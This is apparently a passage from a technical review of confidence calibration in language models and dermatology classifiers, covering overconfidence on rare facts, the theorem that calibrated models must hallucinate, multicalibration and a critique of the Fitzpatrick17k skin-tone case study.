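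Wrong answers that often appear with the subject help to explain the high confidence in errors. Among wrong answers about films and songs, confidence was higher when the answer appeared more often with the subject (partial correlations between 0.14 and 0.66). For example, a model may name a film's producer instead of its director. There was no such pattern for basketball players, whose names seldom appear with any city.

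Ni and colleagues also conclude that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the right ones or to appear more often with the subject. Their figures for ChatGPT only partly support this. For birthplaces, the median popularity was 186 for its wrong answers and 75 for the right answers to the same questions. For films, it was 5 for the wrong answers and 21 for the right ones.

Difficulty could also explain all these results. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Models could therefore be overconfident about rare facts because the questions are hard, just as they could be on a long calculation that may involve nothing rare. If so, rarity would still predict overconfidence, but only as one sign of difficulty among others. Comparing a model's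 overconfidence on rare-fact questions and on calculations that it answers equally accurately would help to separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

### Facts seen once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives a mathematical argument about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, and facts that appear only once in the training data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) restates the theorem and identifies its central quantity as the monofact rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the total number of statements.

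In an invented example of the argument, the training data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Many are repeats, but 200 people's birthdays appear exactly once.

1. The monofact rate is 200/1,000, or 20%.
2. Remove one statement at random. The chance is 20% that no other statement repeats it, so that the remaining 999 do not contain that birthday at all. About 20% of further statements from the same source should therefore be new as well. This is the Good–Turing estimate.
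3. A model that matches the frequencies of its source must give about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never met.
4. Nothing in the data reveals what these birthdays are. Only one of 365 dates is right for each person, so nearly all of the 20% goes to false statements.

The model will therefore state a false birthday nearly 20% of the time. The argument applies to arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only by reading them, but not to systematic facts, such as the sum of two numbers, which follow from a rule.

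In this theorem, "calibrated" means that the model's probabilities match how often statements occur in the source, not how often the model's answers are right. In the birthday example, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for an unknown person is calibrated in both senses. Its confidence in any date is 1/365, and it is right 1 time in 365, so it makes many errors on rare facts without being overconfident about them. The theorem therefore explains why rare facts cause errors, but overconfidence needs a further cause.

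In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and three co-authors explain why the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, tends to produce calibration. They consider all the answers to which a model gives more than a certain probability, and multiply those probabilities by a common factor before rescaling so that the probabilities of all answers sum to 1. If a factor slightly above or below 1 would lower the training loss, training could still improve the model. At a minimum of the loss, no such factor helps, so the model's total probability for these answers matches how often they occur.

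Later training can make calibration worse. The paper reproduces OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. It also argues that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who optimise for them reward guessing. Rewarding guesses would explain high confidence in rare facts better than rarity alone does, but it would cause overconfidence wherever a model has to guess, not only on rare facts.

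According to the same paper, hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had just the first stage of training. A system could answer from a list of known facts and decline every other question. It would never state a false birthday, but its probabilities would no longer match the source, so it would not be calibrated in the theorem's sense.

*Innovation* (2026) separates the theorem's conclusion that a calibrated model must hallucinate from its conclusion that the model does so about as often as new facts occur. Both hold only up to an error term. Unless the unseen facts are about equally probable, this term grows with the amount of training data, and with enough data the theorem guarantees nothing. *Innovation* also derives further lower bounds on how often hallucination occurs, which count against the idea that a large enough training set could prevent it.

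### Typicality as rated by a model

Users of commercial models usually can't see the training data or the probability of a prompt. Qin, Liu and Nguyen (2024), in *Enhancing Healthcare LLM Trust with Atypical Presentations Recalibration*, asked the model itself how typical a medical case was. One of their prompts asks for a rating of the whole scenario. The other has the model list the symptoms and rate each one between 0 (atypical) and 1 (typical). The model also gives an answer and states its confidence C in words. With K ratings a₁ to a_K, the corrected confidence is

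new C = C × (1/K) × Σₖ exp(aₖ − 1)

If every symptom is typical, each exponential is 1 and the confidence stays the same. Suppose the confidence is 0.9 and three symptoms have ratings of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. The exponentials are 0.90, 0.61 and 0.50, which average 0.67, so the confidence falls to 0.60.

The tests used commercial models such as GPT-4 and three sets of medical questions (MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA). The correction lowered calibration error by about 60% and did better than other ways of asking a model for its confidence.

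The formula can only lower confidence, by a factor between 0.37 and 1. Because models' stated confidences tend to be too high, almost any discount would improve their calibration. If a model's stated confidence is 0.9 on every case and it is right on 60% of them, multiplying every confidence by 0.67 makes it calibrated overall without any information about typicality. Better calibration therefore does not show that the typicality ratings matter. Comparing the formula with a constant discount fitted on separate cases would test whether they do.

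The ratings may also measure something other than rarity in training. An unusual presentation of a heart attack is rare in hospitals, but textbooks and exam questions may discuss it often because it is easy to miss. Ni and colleagues found that a model's own estimates of popularity are less informative than real counts. Using all three measures of frequency, their network made the right decision on 83.7% of answers with counts from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, and on 79.0% with the model's estimates.

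### Representations of ambiguity

A model's confidence should also be low when a question has several possible meanings, however common the question is. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, looked for signs of ambiguity inside language models and used them to improve calibration:

1. They collected pairs of sentences, one ambiguous and one a clear rewrite, and recorded the model's activations for both. Activations are the numbers that a layer computes from a text.
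2. They averaged the difference between the two sets of activations. This gave one direction for each of four kinds of ambiguity.
3. They added and subtracted these directions while the model judged whether sentences were ambiguous. They kept the layer where this changed its judgment of ambiguous sentences most, relative to clear ones.
4. They fine-tuned the model to answer questions, with a penalty on changes to the activations outside these directions.

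The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B on AmbigQA, a set of questions that often have more than one reading. The calibration error is a smoothed form of ECE that needs no bins, and F1 measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of a correct one:

| Version of the model | Calibration error | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.543 | 0.554 |
| Ambiguity directions added while answering | 0.458 | 0.504 |
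| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 | 0.628 |
| Fine-tuning with random directions | 0.136 | 0.614 |
| Fine-tuning with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.596 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for more than 90% of the improvement. The ambiguity directions lowered the error a little further. Random directions did not, so the choice of directions seems to matter. But the F1 score was lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

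The experiment concerns ambiguity and does not measure rarity. Nikas and colleagues point out that they did not compare their directions with representations of uncertainty or difficulty. Researchers could use the same procedure to look for a direction that represents rarity, by comparing identically worded questions about famous and obscure subjects. If such a direction predicted errors among answers given with equal confidence, it would be better evidence than a model's own rating.

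### Confidence under rewording

If a prompt's rarity affects a model's confidence, that confidence should change when the same question is worded unusually. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 language models. It compared the confidence in answers with the same meaning across ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question".

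Confidence varied little across the ten wordings. On SciQ, a set of science questions, and on PopQA, its standard deviation averaged between 0.01 and 0.11, depending on the method. Confidence also often varied too little when the answer changed. When Xia and colleagues drew several answers to one question, most methods gave nearly the same confidence to answers with different meanings. One of the ten methods, P(IK), gives them all the same confidence because it is a small classifier that predicts whether the model will answer correctly from the model's internal state right after the question. A score for the rarity of a question has the same limitation, since it is identical for a right and a wrong answer.

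All ten versions were ordinary English, and the questions stayed the same, so the result is weak evidence about unusual prompts. Rewriting each question in both common and improbable wording, with the fact and the answer unchanged, would separate the rarity of the prompt from the rarity of the fact or the answer.

Calibration differed much more between sets of questions than between wordings. These are the average ECEs over all the models for four of the methods:

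| Source of confidence | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| The same after recalibration | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| P(IK) | 0.06 | 0.08 |

PopQA contains many obscure subjects, so the first three rows fit the idea that confidence stays too high on rare facts. However, the two sets also differ in difficulty and style. P(IK) remained nearly calibrated on PopQA, which suggests that a model's internal state contains information about its likely errors there. But P(IK)'s training examples included 2,000 PopQA questions, so its calibration may partly come from learning that models often fail on questions of that form.

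## Effects across skin tones and other subgroups

Most public photographs of skin conditions show light skin, so a diagnostic network trained on them has fewer examples of dark skin to learn from. It can be calibrated on average and still be overconfident on images of dark skin.

Suppose a network makes 1,000 diagnoses with a confidence of 0.8, 900 of them for light-skinned patients and 100 for dark-skinned patients. It gets 738 of the 900 and 62 of the 100 right, so its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches its confidence. Yet it is overconfident by 0.18 for dark-skinned patients and underconfident by only 0.02 for light-skinned patients. If dark-skinned patients made up a smaller share of the total, an even smaller underconfidence for light-skinned patients would offset the same overconfidence in the overall figure.

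### Multicalibration

Measuring calibration separately for light and dark skin would expose this error, but other groups could still hide one. In an invented example, a network makes 400 diagnoses, all with a confidence of 0.8. The table shows how many are right:

| | Under 50 | 50 or older |
|---|---|---|
| **Light skin** | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| **Dark skin** | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

Each row and each column has 160 right answers out of 200, so the network is calibrated for both skin tones and both age groups. But it is overconfident by 0.1 for younger dark-skinned and older light-skinned patients.

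Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, covers such cases by requiring calibration in a whole collection of groups that may overlap. For a classifier's confidence, the requirement is that for every group G in the collection and every confidence level p,

|P(prediction is right | confidence = p, input in G) − p| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. A simple procedure can achieve this:

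1. Find a group and a confidence level at which confidence and accuracy differ by more than α.
2. Shift the confidence of those predictions by the difference.
3. Repeat until no such group is left.

Each shift lowers the average squared error by the share of predictions it affects times the square of the size of the shift. For the younger dark-skinned patients, who make up a quarter of the table, changing 0.8 to 0.7 lowers the error by 0.25 × 0.1², or 0.0025. The squared error can't fall below 0, so the procedure must end if it ignores groups below some minimum size.

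This is difficult because it takes a lot of data. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, so a calibration set of 4,000 images would average about four images per combination.

Xiong and colleagues propose a correction that adjusts a model's confidence according to proximity, and they describe it as a form of multicalibration in which proximity defines the groups. The correction needs no demographic labels, but because it targets calibration on rare inputs, it helps dark-skinned patients only to the extent that their photographs are among those inputs.

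### The Fitzpatrick17k case study

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether atypicality could replace demographic labels in practice. They used Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions. Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021) compiled it from two online atlases for *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*. Annotators assigned each photograph a Fitzpatrick skin type from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest), or "unknown" if they couldn't tell. The dataset also groups the conditions into nine broad classes, such as inflammatory conditions and malignant melanoma.

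For the case study, Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet to predict the nine classes and compared three ways of recalibrating it:

- one temperature for all photographs
- a separate temperature for each skin-tone group, which requires skin-tone labels
- their atypicality-aware method, with its class scores and variable temperature, which doesn't need skin-tone labels

The atypicality-aware method had an accuracy of at least 0.69 in every group, while the other two methods never exceeded 0.63. Its highest ECE in any group was 0.072, close to the other two methods' lowest, 0.062.

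Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that separate temperatures did worse because some groups were too small. The calibration set had 1,950 photographs of types 1 and 2, 1,509 of types 3 and 4, 555 of types 5 and 6, and 131 of unknown type. Small groups could make the fitted temperatures less reliable, but they can't explain the difference in accuracy, because temperature doesn't affect accuracy.

They also make the ECE values noisy. If the test set had about as many photographs of types 5 and 6 as the calibration set, even a perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of about 0.04 on those photographs, assuming its confidences were spread evenly over ten bins.

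### The majority-class check

As in the language-model experiments, the gain in accuracy must come from the class scores. These scores may have raised accuracy just by favouring the most common class. Inflammatory conditions make up 10,886 of the photographs, so a program that always answered "inflammatory" would be right 66% of the time. Before the class scores changed its answers, the fine-tuned network did worse than this program, with at most 63% accuracy in every group.

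How often the constant answer is right depends on skin type. Groh and colleagues report the distribution of skin types among non-neoplastic conditions, which are the inflammatory ones plus genodermatoses (inherited skin diseases). The last column below assumes that inflammatory conditions make up the same share of non-neoplastic ones in every group:

| Skin type | Photographs | Non-neoplastic | "Inflammatory" would be right |
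|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 7,755 | 70% | about 63% |
| 3 and 4 | 6,089 | 74% | about 67% |
| 5 and 6 | 2,168 | 81% | about 73% |
| Unknown | 565 | 68% | about 62% |

A model that always answered "inflammatory" would be right most often for the darkest skin. Class scores that favour "inflammatory" could therefore raise accuracy in that group without correcting anything related to skin tone.

The network's low initial accuracy may be due to how it was trained. Groh and colleagues sampled images of rare conditions more often to compensate for class imbalance when training their own network, which was only 36.1% accurate on the nine classes. If Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained theirs in a similar way, it learned to treat the classes as about equally common. Fitting class scores to a calibration set with the original frequencies would then undo the balancing.

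Suppose such a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.5 for "genodermatosis" and 0.3 for "inflammatory". Inflammatory conditions are 9.1 times as common as genodermatoses in the dataset, so prior correction multiplies the odds in their favour by 9.1. This raises the odds from 0.6 to about 5.5 and changes the answer to "inflammatory", whether or not the photograph is atypical.

The corrected network was right on at least 69% of the photographs overall. Always answering "inflammatory" would have scored 66%, so the network can't have given that answer every time. But it could have reached 69% by recognising every inflammatory condition and only a tenth of everything else, and most of what it missed could be tumours, including malignant ones. Accuracy for each class would show whether this happened.

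The class scores may also explain the better calibration, because a single temperature cannot correct for wrong class frequencies. The case study again lacks a comparison with class scores and a single temperature for all inputs, so it shows that the method as a whole helped, but not whether atypicality contributed.

### Duplicates and wrong labels

Many photographs in Fitzpatrick17k appear more than once. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, checked the 1,425 most similar pairs and confirmed that 98% were duplicates, often with a different crop, resolution or lighting. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025), in *CleanPatrick*, identified 3,556 near-duplicates, about 21% of the dataset.

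The four groups in the case study's calibration set add up to 4,145 photographs, a quarter of 16,577, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues evidently kept the duplicates. If they split the photographs at random, some copies must have ended up in different sets. For example, if they used half the photographs for training, a test photograph's only copy would have a 50% chance of being in the training set.

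Abhishek and colleagues found signs of such leakage in one of the original tests. Removing duplicates and erroneous images shrank the set of dermatologist-verified photographs from 348 to 215. They attribute the earlier, higher accuracy partly to duplicates.

Leakage should help all three recalibration methods, because they start from the same network. But it can also exaggerate the link between typicality and accuracy. A test photograph with a copy in the training set is almost no distance from its nearest neighbour, so it looks typical. The network may also classify it correctly only because it memorised the copy. Predictions on typical photographs would then seem more reliable than they are for new patients.

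Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely. A dermatologist reviewed 504 random photographs for Groh and colleagues and judged 3.4% wrongly labelled. In a study by Gröger and colleagues, medical crowd workers flagged 32% of labels as clearly wrong, but this figure is doubtful because three experts who checked a sample agreed only weakly with one another. *GIST* (2023) reports a simpler kind of error, in which the dataset's label differs from the label on the photograph's source website.

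These estimates are for the 114 specific conditions, and many of the errors would disappear if the conditions were grouped into nine classes. For example, a photograph of psoriasis mislabeled "eczema" would still be correctly classed as inflammatory. Wrong labels affect comparisons between skin tones more if they are more frequent in one group.

Some of the dataset's most atypical images don't show a skin condition. Abhishek and colleagues ranked the images by distance to their nearest neighbours, and the most distant included plants, animals and microscope images. Gröger and colleagues counted 613 off-topic or unusable images. If all of these fell in the least typical tenth, they would make up 37% of it. Overconfidence measured in that tenth would then partly reflect bad data rather than rare conditions or uncommon skin tones.

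### Whether dark skin is atypical

Xiong and colleagues give minority populations as an example of inputs with low proximity. They describe a hypothetical dark-skinned patient with a 40% risk of skin cancer, while a model is 98% confident that there is no cancer. They also cite earlier research in which skin-cancer models performed well on light skin but poorly on dark skin. Neither the hypothetical patient nor the poorer performance shows that photographs of dark skin have low proximity.

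A group can be a minority without being atypical. If an embedding places photographs of light and dark skin together, neither group looks unusual, as happened with the unseen dog breeds. If it places them in separate clusters, each photograph of dark skin may still have many close neighbours in its own cluster.

The Gaussian score can also overlook a minority that is fully separate in the embedding. Suppose 13% of each class's photographs show dark skin, about the share of types 5 and 6 in Fitzpatrick17k, and skin tone affects just one direction of the embedding:

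1. Let D be the distance between the two groups along that direction. The class centre lies 0.13D from the light-skinned group and 0.87D from the dark-skinned one.
2. If the groups are narrow compared with the distance between them, the variance along that direction is 0.13 × 0.87 × D², or 0.113D².
3. Dividing the squared distances by this variance gives about 0.15 for light skin and 6.7 for dark skin, a difference of 6.5.
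4. In an embedding with 2,048 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance of ordinary inputs has a standard deviation of about 64. A difference of 6.5 is barely noticeable.

For a 1% minority, the same calculation gives a difference of 99, which would stand out. The score could detect a 13% minority if skin tone affected many directions at once, so a group's share of the data does not by itself determine whether the score can detect it.

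Accuracy gives indirect evidence. Abhishek and colleagues retrained networks on a cleaned version of Fitzpatrick17k with 11,394 images. The table shows the percentage of test photographs for which a network named the right one of 114 conditions:

| Skin types in training | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Type 5 | Type 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21.7 | 21.1 | 23.7 | 28.6 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
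| 1 and 2 only | – | – | 17.2 | 13.2 | 12.2 | 9.3 |
| 3 and 4 only | 15.1 | 16.4 | – | – | 25.7 | 18.1 |
| 5 and 6 only | 7.9 | 9.8 | 13.2 | 20.2 | – | – |

Networks trained only on the lightest or only on the darkest skin did worse the more the skin type in a test photograph differed from those in their training data. But when the training data included all skin types, accuracy was higher on the darkest types (5 and 6) than on the lightest (1 and 2), although the darkest were much rarer.

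This may be because the mix of conditions differs between skin types and some conditions are easier to recognise. The result still counts against treating every photograph of dark skin as a rare input on which the network will fail, but it does not show whether the network's confidence was too high.

A combination of condition and skin type can be much rarer than either alone. In the original dataset, 25 of the 114 conditions have no photographs of type 6 skin. A network could do well on dark skin overall and still be overconfident when one of those conditions appears on type 6 skin. Ranking photographs by atypicality within each condition and then comparing skin types would show whether the estimators detect such cases.

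Dark skin may be more atypical in other datasets. *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing* (2026) reports that darker skin is severely underrepresented in ISIC 2020 and MILK10k, two widely used collections of close-up skin images.

Leading algorithms from the ISIC 2020 skin-cancer competition often overestimate risk, which can make them underconfident when they classify a lesion as benign. If a patient's risk is 5% and a model estimates 10%, the model still predicts "benign", but with a confidence of 0.90 when 0.95 would be right. An audit of risk estimates by skin tone can therefore find serious errors that are not overconfidence in the sense used for classifiers.

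### When atypicality can replace group labels

A correction based on atypicality doesn't need skin-type labels, which are scarce and unreliable. Groh and colleagues' annotators matched a dermatologist's label for only about a quarter of photographs of skin types 3 and 4, and were within one type for 71%. Of the 1,425 most similar image pairs that Abhishek and colleagues examined, 803 had different skin-type labels. Using such labels to fit a separate temperature for each skin type therefore partly mixes the groups.

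But atypicality can fully replace group labels only if, at equal confidence and equal atypicality, the network is equally accurate in every group:

P(prediction is right | confidence, atypicality, group) = P(prediction is right | confidence, atypicality)

Suppose a network is overconfident by 0.2 on atypical photographs and calibrated on typical ones, whatever the skin tone. Suppose also that half of the photographs of dark skin are atypical, compared with a tenth of those of light skin. The network is then overconfident by an average of 0.10 on dark skin and 0.02 on light skin. Lowering its confidence by 0.2 on atypical photographs corrects the overconfidence in both groups without skin-tone labels.

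A correction based on atypicality fails if the overconfidence has another cause. Suppose wrong labels make the network look overconfident by 0.10 on dark skin at every level of atypicality, while it is calibrated on light skin. If 13% of the photographs at each level show dark skin, the average overconfidence is 0.013 at every level. The correction lowers every confidence by about that much. The network still looks overconfident by 0.087 on dark skin and is now slightly underconfident on light skin.

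Missing information can have the same effect. Groh and colleagues note that signs such as the redness of inflamed skin look different across skin types. If photographs of dark skin show less of the evidence needed for a diagnosis, a network may be less accurate on them however many it was trained on. Its confidence should then be lower on these photographs, but atypicality cannot indicate this if they are common in the training data.

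Researchers can use a small test set with reliable group labels to check whether the substitution works, even if the correction itself uses no labels. For each group, they would compare average confidence with accuracy after the correction, and repeat this at different levels of confidence if there is enough data. With 555 photographs and an accuracy of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.019, so they could detect a gap of 4 percentage points at two standard errors. The Diverse Dermatology Images dataset, which *DermDiff* (2025) uses for testing, has 656 images in three skin-tone groups. If the groups are about equal in size, researchers could detect a gap within one of them only if it were at least 6 points.
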